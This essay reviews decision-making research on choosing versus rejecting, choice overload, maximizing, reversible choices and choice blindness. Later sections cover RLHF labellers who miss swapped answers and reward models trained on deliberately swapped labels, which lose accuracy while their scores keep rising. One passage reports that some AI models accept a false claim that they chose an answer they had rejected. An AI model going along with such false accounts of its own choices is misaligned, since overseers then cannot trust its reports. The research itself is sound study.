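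### Choosing and rejecting

The wording of the question can also affect what people notice when they compare. Shafir (1993) asked people to imagine serving on a jury that had to give one of two divorced parents sole custody of a child. Parent A was average or moderate in everything, including income, health and rapport with the child. Parent B had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work, had minor health problems and had an extremely active social life. Parent B was the choice of 64 percent of people when they were asked who should get custody, and of 55 percent when they were asked who should be denied it.

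The two figures add up to 119 percent, but they would add up to 100 if denying one parent were simply the reverse of choosing the other. Shafir proposed that people look for reasons to choose an option when they have to choose, and for reasons to reject one when they have to reject. Parent B offers plenty of both. By the same logic, a woman deciding which of two jobs to take might pick the one she would have turned down had she been deciding which to refuse. This inconsistency shows that the question affects the answer, but not which question leads to the better decision.

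In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication of all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Each problem had an option with more good and more bad features than the rest. Each total in the table is the percentage who chose that option plus the percentage who rejected it, so Shafir's theory predicts totals above 100.

| Problem | Total in 1993 | Total in 2021 |
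|---|---|---|
| Custody | 119 | 102 |
| Vacation spots | 115 | 96 |
| Courses | 110 | 95 |
| Two lotteries, first pair | 125 | 113 |
| Two lotteries, second pair | 117 | 119 |
| Ice cream flavours | 117 | 103 |
| Political candidates | 113 | 80 |
| Three lotteries | 117 | 90 |

Only the two problems with pairs of lotteries clearly supported the theory. The political candidates and the three lotteries significantly contradicted it, and the other four problems showed no reliable effect. The average effect size fell from 0.32 to −0.01.

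Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for a rival idea that Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997. He thought that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options count for more when they choose. The better option overall should therefore do better when people choose than when they reject, and the worse option should do worse. The results for the candidates fit this prediction. Only 9 percent of people chose the candidate with more good and bad features, but 29 percent kept that candidate when asked whom to reject.

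Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that people now saw some of the features differently. In new surveys, people rated "average working hours" and "reasonable rapport with the child" as clearly good, though people in the original pilot tests had found them neutral, so Parent A was no longer a bland alternative. Shafir and Cheek wrote two new versions of the custody problem using features that people now rated as intended. In the two preregistered studies, each with more than 550 people, the totals for Parent B were 128 and 119 percent.

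The replication team replied that nobody can tell in advance which materials have dated, and that more than 60 percent of the classic experiments they had rerun, mostly in the original wording, had replicated. The lottery results partly support each side. Odds and prizes don't become dated, and both problems with two lotteries replicated, as Shafir and Cheek would expect. But the problem with three lotteries did not, and changing social norms can't easily explain that.

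The new custody results are good evidence that the effect exists. They also suggest that it is narrower than Shafir's original eight problems made it look, because researchers had to balance the options' features carefully to produce it, which doesn't happen with real parents, jobs and holidays.

### When to compare

Comparisons often reveal things that matter, so the loudspeaker example does not mean that people should stop comparing. Hsee and colleagues describe a survey that asked people how much they would pay to save birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Groups told that there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds offered an average of $80, $78 and $88, respectively. People had no way of telling whether 2,000 dead birds was a lot. Later research found that people respond much more to differences in scale when each person judges several amounts. Comparing is better here because the number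 of birds that survive matters more than how that number feels to a donor.

Hsee and colleagues think comparing is better in most cases. They cite Frisch and Jones (1993), in which people described one decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The two decisions differed most in whether people had considered alternatives when making them. But these were recollections, and a person who regrets buying a house may find it easy to remember not having looked at others.

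It is sometimes harder to tell whether comparing options leads to a better or worse choice. In an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), people considered two ways to end a dispute with a neighbour. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each side $500. When people compared the two, 75 percent found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they judged them one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal one higher. Comparing the settlements makes it clear to people that they would get $100 less from the equal one. But they would still live next door to the neighbour, and if the unfairness still bothers them after they have spent the money, the separate judgment may have been wiser.

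Hsee and Zhang advise people to choose in the mode in which they will experience the result. A woman buying a dress for a party should compare dresses, because the guests will compare them too. Someone buying loudspeakers should listen to one pair, write down an overall impression, have a cup of tea and then listen to the other pair in a different room. An admissions officer should compare applicants, because the aim is to find the most able students, not to have a pleasant experience. This advice follows from the theory, but Hsee and Zhang did not test whether people who choose loudspeakers this way are happier with them.

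Looking up what is normal is not always a substitute for comparing, because a number can be easy to evaluate and still make no difference to the person using the product. It helps with exam scores, where a higher number means a better applicant. But the students who learned the range of distortion ratings became willing to pay more for the CD player with the better rating, even when they saw it alone, although knowing the range didn't help them hear the difference.

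It also matters who arranged the comparison. When a shopper sees two models side by side with one number printed large, someone else may have chosen which difference stands out. Hsee points out that a manufacturer should advertise its product next to a rival's if the product's advantages are hard to judge alone, and by itself if they are obvious.

The woman with two job offers can consider them separately as well as side by side. On one evening she could imagine an ordinary week in the tedious job without thinking about the other, and on another evening do the same for the interesting job. She should still compare the two contracts, because a difference in pension contributions will matter in thirty years even if she doesn't notice it until then.

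## More options, longer searches and choices kept open

The woman with two job offers could also turn both down and look for a third. Economists have traditionally assumed that extra options can't make anyone worse off, because people can ignore the ones they don't want. Psychologists who doubt this often cite another jam experiment, in which shoppers saw either a few jams or many and didn't write down any reasons.

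### Twenty-four jams or six

On two Saturdays, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table with either 24 or six jams in an upmarket grocery store. Shoppers could taste as many as they liked, and anyone who came to the table got a coupon for a dollar off. Collins (2014) recounts in *Not the jam study again* that 60 percent of passing shoppers stopped at the large display and 40 percent at the small one. But only 3 percent of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with almost 30 percent at the small one.

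A smaller share of passersby bought jam at the large display, so the result can't be explained entirely by curious people who may have stopped there without meaning to buy anything. Of every 100 people who passed the large display, 60 stopped and about two bought jam, compared with 40 who stopped and about 12 who bought at the small one.

A shopper who leaves without jam hasn't necessarily made a bad choice, so other results from the same research are more relevant here. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) report in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* that people with fewer options were also more satisfied with what they chose. Students offered six topics for an extra-credit essay were more likely to write one, and wrote better essays, than students offered 30.

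Iyengar and Lepper suggested several reasons. With more options, people are more likely to miss the best one, and expecting to regret this may spoil their pleasure in what they chose. Comparing 30 options is also so much work that some people give up and pick almost at random, and they may then not bother to talk themselves into liking the result. Schwartz adds that people raise their standards when they have more options and blame themselves more when they are disappointed. For example, customers who could have picked another telephone company may blame themselves for bad service that they would have blamed on a monopoly.

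### Two meta-analyses

Choice overload is the idea that too many options make people less willing to choose, or less happy with what they choose. Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder (2010), in *Can there ever be too many options?*, pooled 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 people and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. According to Research Live's *New frontiers*, 16 of the 29 papers in the analysis were unpublished, so publication bias is less of a worry than usual. Collins writes that one of the experiments repeated the jam study in an upmarket German supermarket and found no effect, and that others found none with chocolates or jelly beans.

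The results varied widely around that average, with more options putting people off in some experiments and helping in others. *Too many choices?* (2010), a University of Chicago press release, reports that people did better with more options when they already had clear preferences. But Scheibehenne and his co-authors could not identify any circumstances that reliably produced overload.

In their meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) found that overload was more likely when the decision was difficult (because of time pressure, for example), when the options were hard to compare, when people were unsure what they wanted, and when they mainly wanted to decide with little effort. Once these conditions were taken into account, the overall effect of a larger selection was significant. Experiments detected overload equally well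 whether they measured satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice or switching to another option. This partly answers the objection that leaving without buying jam does people no harm.

Both teams can be right. Suppose that in 30 experiments people know what they want, and a larger selection reduces overload by 0.2 standard deviations. In another 20 they don't, and a larger selection increases overload by 0.3. The average over all 50 experiments is (30 × −0.2 + 20 × 0.3) / 50, or zero. But an analyst who gives the two kinds of situation equal weight gets an average of 0.05, and one who looks only at unsure people gets 0.3. The overall effect therefore depends on which situations researchers studied and how an analyst weights them. A shop deciding whether to offer fewer jams would learn more from the two separate figures than from any average.

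The weakness of this reconciliation is that analysts sort the experiments after seeing the results, and with enough possible conditions they can explain almost any pattern. A better test would be to predict a new experiment's result from its conditions. Some findings also don't fit the reconciliation well. *Choice overload*, a reference entry on a behavioral economics website, cites research by Hadar and Sood (2014) suggesting that shops should offer more choice where customers feel ignorant, as with wine, and less where they feel knowledgeable, as with soft drinks. If customers who feel ignorant are also the ones who are unsure what they want, we would expect the opposite. According to *Overchoice and motivation* (2023), a chapter in an online textbook, Reutskaja and colleagues (2022) found that feeling one has too few options predicts dissatisfaction more reliably than feeling one has too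 many.

The 2000 experiment therefore doesn't support a general rule that people choose better from fewer options. Collins repeats the journalist Tim Harford's point that companies make good products partly because customers can go elsewhere. None of the experiments could test this.

### Seeking the best or taking what is good enough

People can choose from many options without examining them all. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon argued that people can almost never find the best option, because the world is too complicated and their capacity to process information is too limited. He thought they satisfice instead, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. People who maximize look for the best option, so they can't be sure they have finished until they have checked every one. Checking 400 television channels for ten seconds each would take about 67 minutes.

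Satisficing can work almost as well as a much longer search. Suppose apartments are equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100. Someone who takes the first one above 80 will look at five on average, since one in five is good enough, and will get an average quality of 90. Someone who looks at 20 and takes the best will average about 95. The 15 extra viewings add about five points, so they aren't worthwhile if the time and trouble of each one outweighs a third of a point. A satisficer with a standard of 30, however, would average only 65, so the result depends heavily on setting a sensible standard.

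Schwartz and colleagues wanted to know whether some people habitually maximize and whether they are less happy. They gave questionnaires to 1,747 people, including students, nurses, passengers at a train station and people waiting for jury duty. Their maximization scale has 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Six are mainly about looking for alternatives, such as checking other radio stations during a song one likes. Four are about difficulty choosing, such as struggling to pick a video, and three are about high standards, such as never settling for second best.

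People who scored higher were less happy (a correlation of −.25) and more depressed (.34). They also scored higher on a separate regret scale (.52), which includes statements about wondering how a different choice would have turned out. When Schwartz and colleagues adjusted for regret, the correlation with happiness shrank from −.25 to −.08. This fits the idea that maximizers are less happy because they regret more, but the researchers note that it doesn't establish causation.

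The scale is disputed, partly because people can agree with some of its statements without being maximizers. One statement is about finding it hard to buy a gift for a friend, which can be true of someone who doesn't want the best possible gift. Another is about often daydreaming of a very different life from one's own. Unhappy people will agree with that however they make choices, so the scale partly measures the unhappiness it is supposed to predict. The statements about high standards, which are closest to Simon's idea of maximizing, have the weakest correlations with the rest of the scale (.20 to .28, compared with .31 to .46 for the others). The scale's published reliability of .71 implies that two statements typically correlate only about .16.

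High standards by themselves may do no harm. At the train station, Schwartz and colleagues also measured perfectionism, with statements such as "One of my goals is to be perfect in everything I do". Perfectionists tended to score higher on maximization, but they were as happy as other people, if not slightly happier. The maximization scale seems to measure something lasting. When 102 students took it four times in nine months, their first scores correlated with their later ones at between .73 and .82.

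### Better-paid jobs and less satisfaction

Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, studied maximizing during students' job searches. They recruited 548 students in their final year at 11 American colleges and universities and gave them 11 of the 13 statements in November 2001. They surveyed them again in February and May as the students applied for jobs and accepted offers. The table compares the half who scored higher on maximizing with the half who scored lower.

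| | Maximizers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted job (1–9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings in November (1–9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in February (1–9) | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in May (1–9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |

Maximizers earned 20 percent more but were less satisfied, by about a third of a standard deviation. Maximizing still predicted higher pay after Iyengar and colleagues adjusted for sex, university rank, grades and subject, though some of the 20 percent might be because maximizers were more often men and more often at top universities. Maximizers didn't get significantly more interviews or offers. They relied more on company rankings, advice from family and comparisons with their peers, which accounted for part of their higher pay. People who go by rankings may give salary more weight, and anyone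 comparing job offers tends to overrate differences in salary anyway.

The students reported their satisfaction when they accepted the job, before starting work. One of the two questions was how confident they were that they had made the right choice. A student who has looked into 30 employers knows of more jobs that might have been better, so lower confidence could be an accurate judgment rather than a sign of harm. Both groups were also fairly satisfied. Many people would accept half a point less satisfaction on a nine-point scale for an extra $7,430 a year, especially if the doubts fade once they start work.

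Iyengar and colleagues think that searching for the best job caused the dissatisfaction by making students think about jobs they didn't have. Students who scored high on maximizing fantasized more about other jobs in February and were more likely to wish in May that they had pursued more options. Adjusting for these two answers halved the link between maximizing and lower satisfaction. The answers still predicted satisfaction after the researchers also adjusted for how bad students had felt in November, which suggests to them that maximizers weren't just unhappy people.

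The figures on negative feelings are evidence against the idea that the search made maximizers unhappy. Maximizers already felt worse in November, by 0.73 points, and by May the gap had narrowed to 0.59. It should have grown if the search were the cause. The comparison is rough because some students dropped out and the questions changed slightly in May. Disliking a job may also have made students wish they had pursued more options, rather than the reverse, particularly as they answered both questions in the same survey. Supporters of the causal account can reply that the students had begun searching by November, so the search could explain some of the early gap.

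Only an experiment could settle this, such as one that randomly assigned some students to apply for 10 jobs and others to apply for 30. The closest existing evidence comes from choice-overload studies, in which researchers randomly assigned people more or fewer options. The average effect in these studies was about zero, which makes it harder to believe that a wide search generally causes regret, though comparing jelly beans for a few minutes is very different from looking for work for six months. For now, the likelier explanation seems to be that people prone to regret search more, rather than that searching alone makes people regretful, but both could be true.

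In Scientific American's *The Tyranny of Choice*, Schwartz adds that maximizers take longer to recover when a purchase disappoints them. Shoppers can limit such disappointments by buying only what they can return, and most people like having that option.

### Photographs that could go back

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, asked whether being able to change a choice makes people happier with it. They offered Harvard students a free photography course in which each student took 12 meaningful pictures of life at the university and learned to print two of them. The experimenter asked each student to give up one print, supposedly for the files at the project's headquarters in England. Some students could swap the prints over the next few days, while the others had to make a final choice.

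Over the next few days, students whose choice was final came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than students who could still swap did (p = .03). Other students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference. The students who could swap did not seem to notice the effect either, since they were about as content with their situation as those who could not. The difference in preference was much the same a week later, when nobody could swap any longer.

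That analysis included only 25 students, and Gilbert and Ebert had told them before they chose whether they could swap. Students who knew their choice was final may have chosen more carefully. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between those they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter told them only afterwards whether they could exchange the poster within a month. About half the students ranked the posters again 15 minutes later, and the rest predicted how they would rank them.

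The chosen poster rose by an average of 0.71 places among students who couldn't exchange it and fell by 0.07 among those who could. The two groups had chosen under identical conditions, so more careful choosing can't explain the difference. But the comparison is based on 29 students and only just reaches significance (p = .05).

Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. Of these students, 66.3 percent preferred the version with the option to exchange, which had left people less satisfied.

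### How a final choice changes what people notice

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people who are unhappy with something first try to change it, and change how they see it only when that fails. They go out with someone else after a dull date, but remind themselves that a dull spouse has a good heart. Someone who can't return a tiny sports car may enjoy feeling as if they are in a space capsule, while someone who can return it keeps wondering whether it is too small. People don't foresee this change in how they see things, so they don't realize that keeping a choice open can prevent it.

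The older theory of cognitive dissonance gives a similar account, in which people feel uneasy about what they gave up and relieve this by thinking better of what they took. But Gilbert and Ebert point out that this theory could also have predicted the opposite result. A student who keeps a print despite being able to swap it has, in effect, chosen it twice, and might feel even more need to justify it. As an alternative to dissonance, Lee and Daunizeau (2020) argue in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* that people revise their valuations while they are still deciding, because this helps them decide. That may well happen, but it can't explain the poster result, since the students learned whether they could exchange the poster only after they had decided.

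Researchers at the University of Amsterdam looked for the adjustment more directly. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three studies in which people who had made a final choice more readily thought of the good points of what they had chosen and the bad points of what they had rejected. When people could still change their minds, the opposite tended to happen. In the experiments in *Keeping one's options open*, a reversible decision also stayed on people's minds, left them with less working memory for other things and made them regret their choice more. In the Leiden Psychology Blog post *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, one of the researchers describes buying skis that she couldn't return and boots that she could. She was delighted with the skis but spent her whole skiing holiday wondering whether the boots were too small.

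*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility: An Empirical Overview* calls the evidence for lower satisfaction with reversible choices unequivocal, but there isn't much of it. *Having second thoughts*, a 2013 doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, reports that very few studies had compared reversible and final choices. Neither the photograph experiment nor the poster experiment seems to have been replicated in a preregistered study. The Amsterdam results are consistent with both experiments, but we can't tell from them how large the loss of satisfaction is.

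It is also unclear how long the adjustment lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a paper on preferences for smells, describes two older experiments with conflicting results. In one, by Frey and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to books they had chosen, both immediately and half an hour later. In the other, by Walster, people choosing between jobs regretted their choice after four minutes, favoured it after 15 and returned to their original ratings after 90. Gilbert and Ebert measured liking for the posters after 15 minutes, when Walster's participants favoured their choice most. The effect they found with photographs lasted more than a week, which is better evidence that the adjustment can persist.

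Putting off a decision is another way to keep options open. In *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, people read about imaginary choices, said what they would do and rated how satisfied they were with that. The average rating was 54.75 among those who deferred the decision, 70.45 among those who chose an option and 73.33 among those who refused what was on offer. But people chose whether to defer, and they may have deferred the choices they liked least.

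### When to keep a choice open

Keeping a choice open also lets people correct mistakes. If the boots really are too small, it is better to notice that than to come to like them. Gilbert and Ebert accept that the freedom to change one's mind is valuable when people know little about an option beforehand and could make a terrible mistake, as with a job or a marriage. A final choice also doesn't guarantee satisfaction. The women in the poster study presumably couldn't exchange their posters, yet those who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied weeks later.

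Whether a trial period is worth having depends on how often people need it to get out of a bad choice. Suppose that being free to leave lowers a tenant's enjoyment of an apartment by half a point on a ten-point scale, and that escaping from a dreadful apartment is worth six points. If one apartment in 20 is dreadful, the freedom to leave gains the tenant 0.3 points on average, which is less than the half point lost. If one in five is dreadful, it gains 1.2 points and is clearly worth having.

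This assumes that tenants in dreadful apartments leave. In the photograph experiment, only one student asked to swap, and the Leiden blog suggests that people feel they already own what they first chose and don't want to lose it. If only half the tenants who should leave do, the gain falls from 1.2 points to 0.6, barely more than the loss. A tenant who wants a trial period could therefore decide beforehand what would justify leaving, and stop reconsidering once the trial is over.

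## Defending choices one did not make

The students who couldn't exchange a photograph came to like the one they kept, but they all knew which one they had chosen. People don't always notice when someone swaps their choice for another. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it.

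For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give the person the face they had rejected. A card showing the other face was hidden behind each photograph. When the person pointed to their choice, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the chosen photograph with a sleeve. The person picked up the card and explained why they had chosen that face.

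Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that something had been wrong raised the total to no more than 26 percent. Participants missed swaps between quite different faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. Unlimited time to choose helped only a little. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

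Raters who didn't know which reasons followed a swap found those reasons as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some were clearly invented, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman but was shown a dark-haired one said they liked her dark hair. Others clearly referred to the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. A single answer can be enough to show that a person is wrong about why they made a choice, whereas Nisbett and Wilson needed a whole group's choices to show that shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a stocking.

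Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tried a similar trick on 180 shoppers at a Swedish supermarket. Each shopper compared two jams and two teas, then sampled the preferred one again and explained the choice. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so the experimenter could switch the contents by turning a jar upside down. Shoppers noticed about 14 percent of swaps immediately. The total was about a third including shoppers who, when asked later, claimed to have noticed, and those who only remarked that the sample now seemed stronger or sweeter. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers detected fewer than half of the swaps.

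### Do the invented reasons change what people like?

Inventing reasons for a swapped choice can do harm because people often don't return to their original preference. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people, then had them choose from the same pairs again without any swaps. People picked their original choice again 93.3 percent of the time if they had received the face they chose, but only 56.6 percent of the time after a swap.

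After swaps that went unnoticed, 43.8 percent of people still preferred the face they had first chosen, so most now preferred the one they had rejected. But people may be more likely to miss a swap when they like both faces about equally, and they would then change their minds more often even without a swap. The 56.6 percent is more reliable because it also includes the swaps people noticed, and the experimenter chose which pairs to swap at random.

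People also spent longer looking at the rejected face after a swap, and familiarity can make a face more attractive. In a second experiment, the researchers showed some people the rejected face for ten seconds without pretending they had chosen it. This lowered consistency from 88.3 to 78.3 percent, while a swap lowered it from 83.3 to 61.6 percent. Johansson and colleagues conclude that familiarity can't explain the effect. It probably can't explain all of it, but each group had only 20 people, so it could explain a good part.

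Everyone who received a swapped face also had to explain the choice, so these experiments can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of believing one had made the choice. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, separated the two in experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to put the Swedish state back in charge of schools. The experimenter then went over four answers with them, including two that the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out their position, while the other half also explained it. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong.

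Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later, on paper. The table combines both experiments and shows how far their views had moved towards the false answer on a 100-point scale.

| Response to the altered answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, only read it out | 3.0 | 1.5 |
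| Corrected it, also explained it | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepted it, only read it out | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it, also explained it | 30.3 | 20.2 |

A week after people accepted an altered answer, their responses were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original answer in 41 percent of cases in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12 and 17 percent.

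The table shows about twice as large a change after a week when people explained the false answers they had accepted, but explaining may not account for all of that difference. The researchers randomly assigned people to explain their answers, but they did not randomly assign who accepted a false one. In both experiments, people who had to explain corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered answers, although neither difference was statistically reliable. Those who still accepted a false answer after having to defend it may therefore have already had weaker views. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about three points to the shift in each experiment, and neither increase was statistically significant. Asking for reasons may help some people catch a mistake while pulling those who miss it further from their original view.

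The poster study offers a similar explanation for that pull, since the women in it adopted the opinion their written reasons implied. However, people who talked longer about a false answer they had accepted didn't change their views more. Strandberg and colleagues think people partly work out what they believe from what they seem to have said, much as they would work out someone else's opinion. On this view, each reason people give is further evidence to them of what they think.

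How long such changes last is uncertain. Strandberg and colleagues report that an earlier experiment on faces (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*) found a change in preference immediately but none a week later. The political experiments tracked participants' views for about a week at most.

It is also debatable whether the new preferences are worse. The only standard for judging them here is the person's own earlier choice, and someone who comes to like the other jam has lost little. Strandberg and colleagues find it encouraging that people can find arguments for a position they had opposed. But the participants had learned nothing new about Swedish schools and changed their minds because of a false report about themselves.

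### The people who label AI answers

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Each pick, or label, helps train a reward model, a program that scores answers. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the swap on 50 people doing this kind of work online. Each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, labeled as their selection, and asked them to justify choosing it. The participants did not object to 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person chose an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, as specific and accurate.

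The 91 percent includes cases in which people may not have invented a reason. In 34.5 percent of cases, the justification matched the answer they had originally chosen. One person, for example, praised a detail about what Columbus wanted to do that appeared only in the original answer. In another 35.5 percent, the justification was too vague to match either answer, and in only 21 percent was it clearly about the substituted one. Wu treats the justifications that matched the original answer as a sign of memory without awareness. A simpler explanation is that some people wrote from memory and barely looked at the text on the screen, in which case they were careless rather than mistaken about what they had chosen.

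The swap came after people had clicked, and an ordinary labelling platform would have recorded the click correctly, so the 91 percent figure does not mean that 91 percent of labels are wrong. The participants' agreement with existing labels for the same pairs is more informative. It was 56.1 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also deliberately swapped some of the labels in a public collection of about 160,000 pairs and trained reward models on the result. These models turn the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

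P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With equal scores, the probability is 50 percent. If people prefer A 88 percent of the time, the model should learn a gap of about 2. If someone swaps 30 percent of the labels at random, A wins in 0.88 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 65 percent of the labels. The model then still ranks A above B, but with a gap of only about 0.6.

The table compares this invented example with what happened to the smaller of Wu's two models. Accuracy is how often a model gives the higher score to the answer the original labeller preferred.

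| Labels swapped | Gap in the example | Loss of accuracy in the smaller model, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | – |
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

In the experiment, swapping about 16 percent of labels halved the average gap in the smaller model, while halving it in the larger model took about 33 percent. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the damage. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps did far more harm than swapping the same number on the pairs with the largest gaps. People may also be most likely to miss swaps on the pairs with the smallest gaps, though Wu tested that only on AI models.

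Wu then used the models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A model trained with half its labels swapped picked no better than chance, which was inevitable because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. More worryingly, the scores this model gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so its developers would have thought they were making progress.

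Replacing the labellers with AI models wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Wu told 15 models, most of them well behind the best models of late 2026, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim between 4 and 33 percent of the time. Some needed to see their earlier reasoning to catch the error, and without it one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

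### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't reflect preferences at all, even before any swap. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In one collection of ratings, the same person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100 out of 100. This person probably had no view of the reply, rather than one that kept changing.

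The researchers distinguish such empty answers from preferences constructed on the spot, which contain some information. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A developer might reasonably keep the Kanye ratings and discard those of "Hello". The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and classified 57 percent as empty and 32 percent as constructed. But they chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the figures don't show what share of all labels is empty.

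Their most striking result concerns ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. The less consistent half of raters had scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average, on a 100-point scale, so their inconsistency doesn't simply average out.

This shows that the verdict depends on whose ratings count, but not that the consistent raters are right. Someone who rates almost everything 95 or higher will look very consistent because the scale leaves little room to vary, so some of the link between consistency and high harm ratings could come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

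### Small samples, trivial choices and polite participants

Most of these experiments are small, but that is less of a problem for showing that people miss swaps than for showing how the swaps affect them later. If people usually noticed swaps, a group of 50 would almost never miss 91 percent of them. Other researchers have also found the effect. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 percent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 percent between sad ones. There is less evidence that swaps change later preferences, and even less that giving reasons enlarges the change.

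Few people care much about a stranger's face or the taste of a jam, so for *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers about moral principles and current controversies. Of the participants, 69 percent missed at least one of two changes. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers before a Swedish general election, on issues that divided the two main coalitions. People detected no more than 22 percent of the changes, and some shifted their voting intentions. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shift in Argentina.

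A strong view offers some protection against choice blindness. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people were more confident about the answers they later corrected than about those they let stand (70 versus 56 out of 100 in the first experiment, and 77 versus 58 in the second). People who did better on three puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem, also corrected more answers. Being involved in politics made no clear difference. Choice blindness is therefore most likely when people don't have a firm preference, which is also when they are most likely to want help working out what they prefer.

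Some people may notice a swap and be too polite to mention it. Shoppers promised their chosen tea as a gift reported noticing only 20 percent of tea swaps, compared with 46 percent for shoppers not promised a gift. Hall and colleagues had expected the gift to make people more attentive. They suspect that people without a gift claimed to have noticed more than they did, but it seems at least as likely that gratitude kept the others quiet. However, the gift made no difference with jam, and many participants seemed astonished when they learned of the trick.

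Measurements of people's eyes conflict on whether people notice swaps they don't report. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and Johansson and colleagues mention an experiment in which pupils widened after reported swaps but not after unreported ones. But in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) report evidence that some people detect swaps without saying so. In Argentina, people were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't object to them. The true rate of blindness is therefore probably lower than the headline figures, though politeness alone can't easily explain why people chose differently when they saw the faces again.

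### Telling people what they said they wanted

Some reflection aids summarize a person's answers and ask whether the summary is right. If a user accepts a wrong summary, the error stays in the record, so it hardly matters whether the user didn't notice it or was too polite to object. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and users accept all the accurate ones. If they also accept half of the wrong ones, as in the political experiments, 50 of the 950 accepted summaries are wrong, or 5.3 percent. If they accept 91 percent of the wrong ones, as the labellers did, 9.2 percent of accepted summaries are wrong, which is barely better than the original 10 percent.

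People who accept a false report of their preferences may also come to hold those preferences. Someone who is wrongly told by a decision aid that they value salary above interesting work, and is then asked why, may come up with good reasons and give salary more weight the following week. A second questionnaire would then seem to confirm the report. It is usually sensible to trust a record of one's own answers, since memory is fallible and most records are accurate, but that trust makes an inaccurate record more dangerous.

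An aid could reduce the risk by asking people an important question again before showing them their earlier answer, then pointing out any difference. It could also quote their exact words and keep the rejected option in view, since the experiments with photographs, jars and labelling pages all hid it. It should request any reasons only after the person has checked the record. None of these experiments tested such safeguards, and people accepted half of the false political answers even though they had a button for correcting mistakes.

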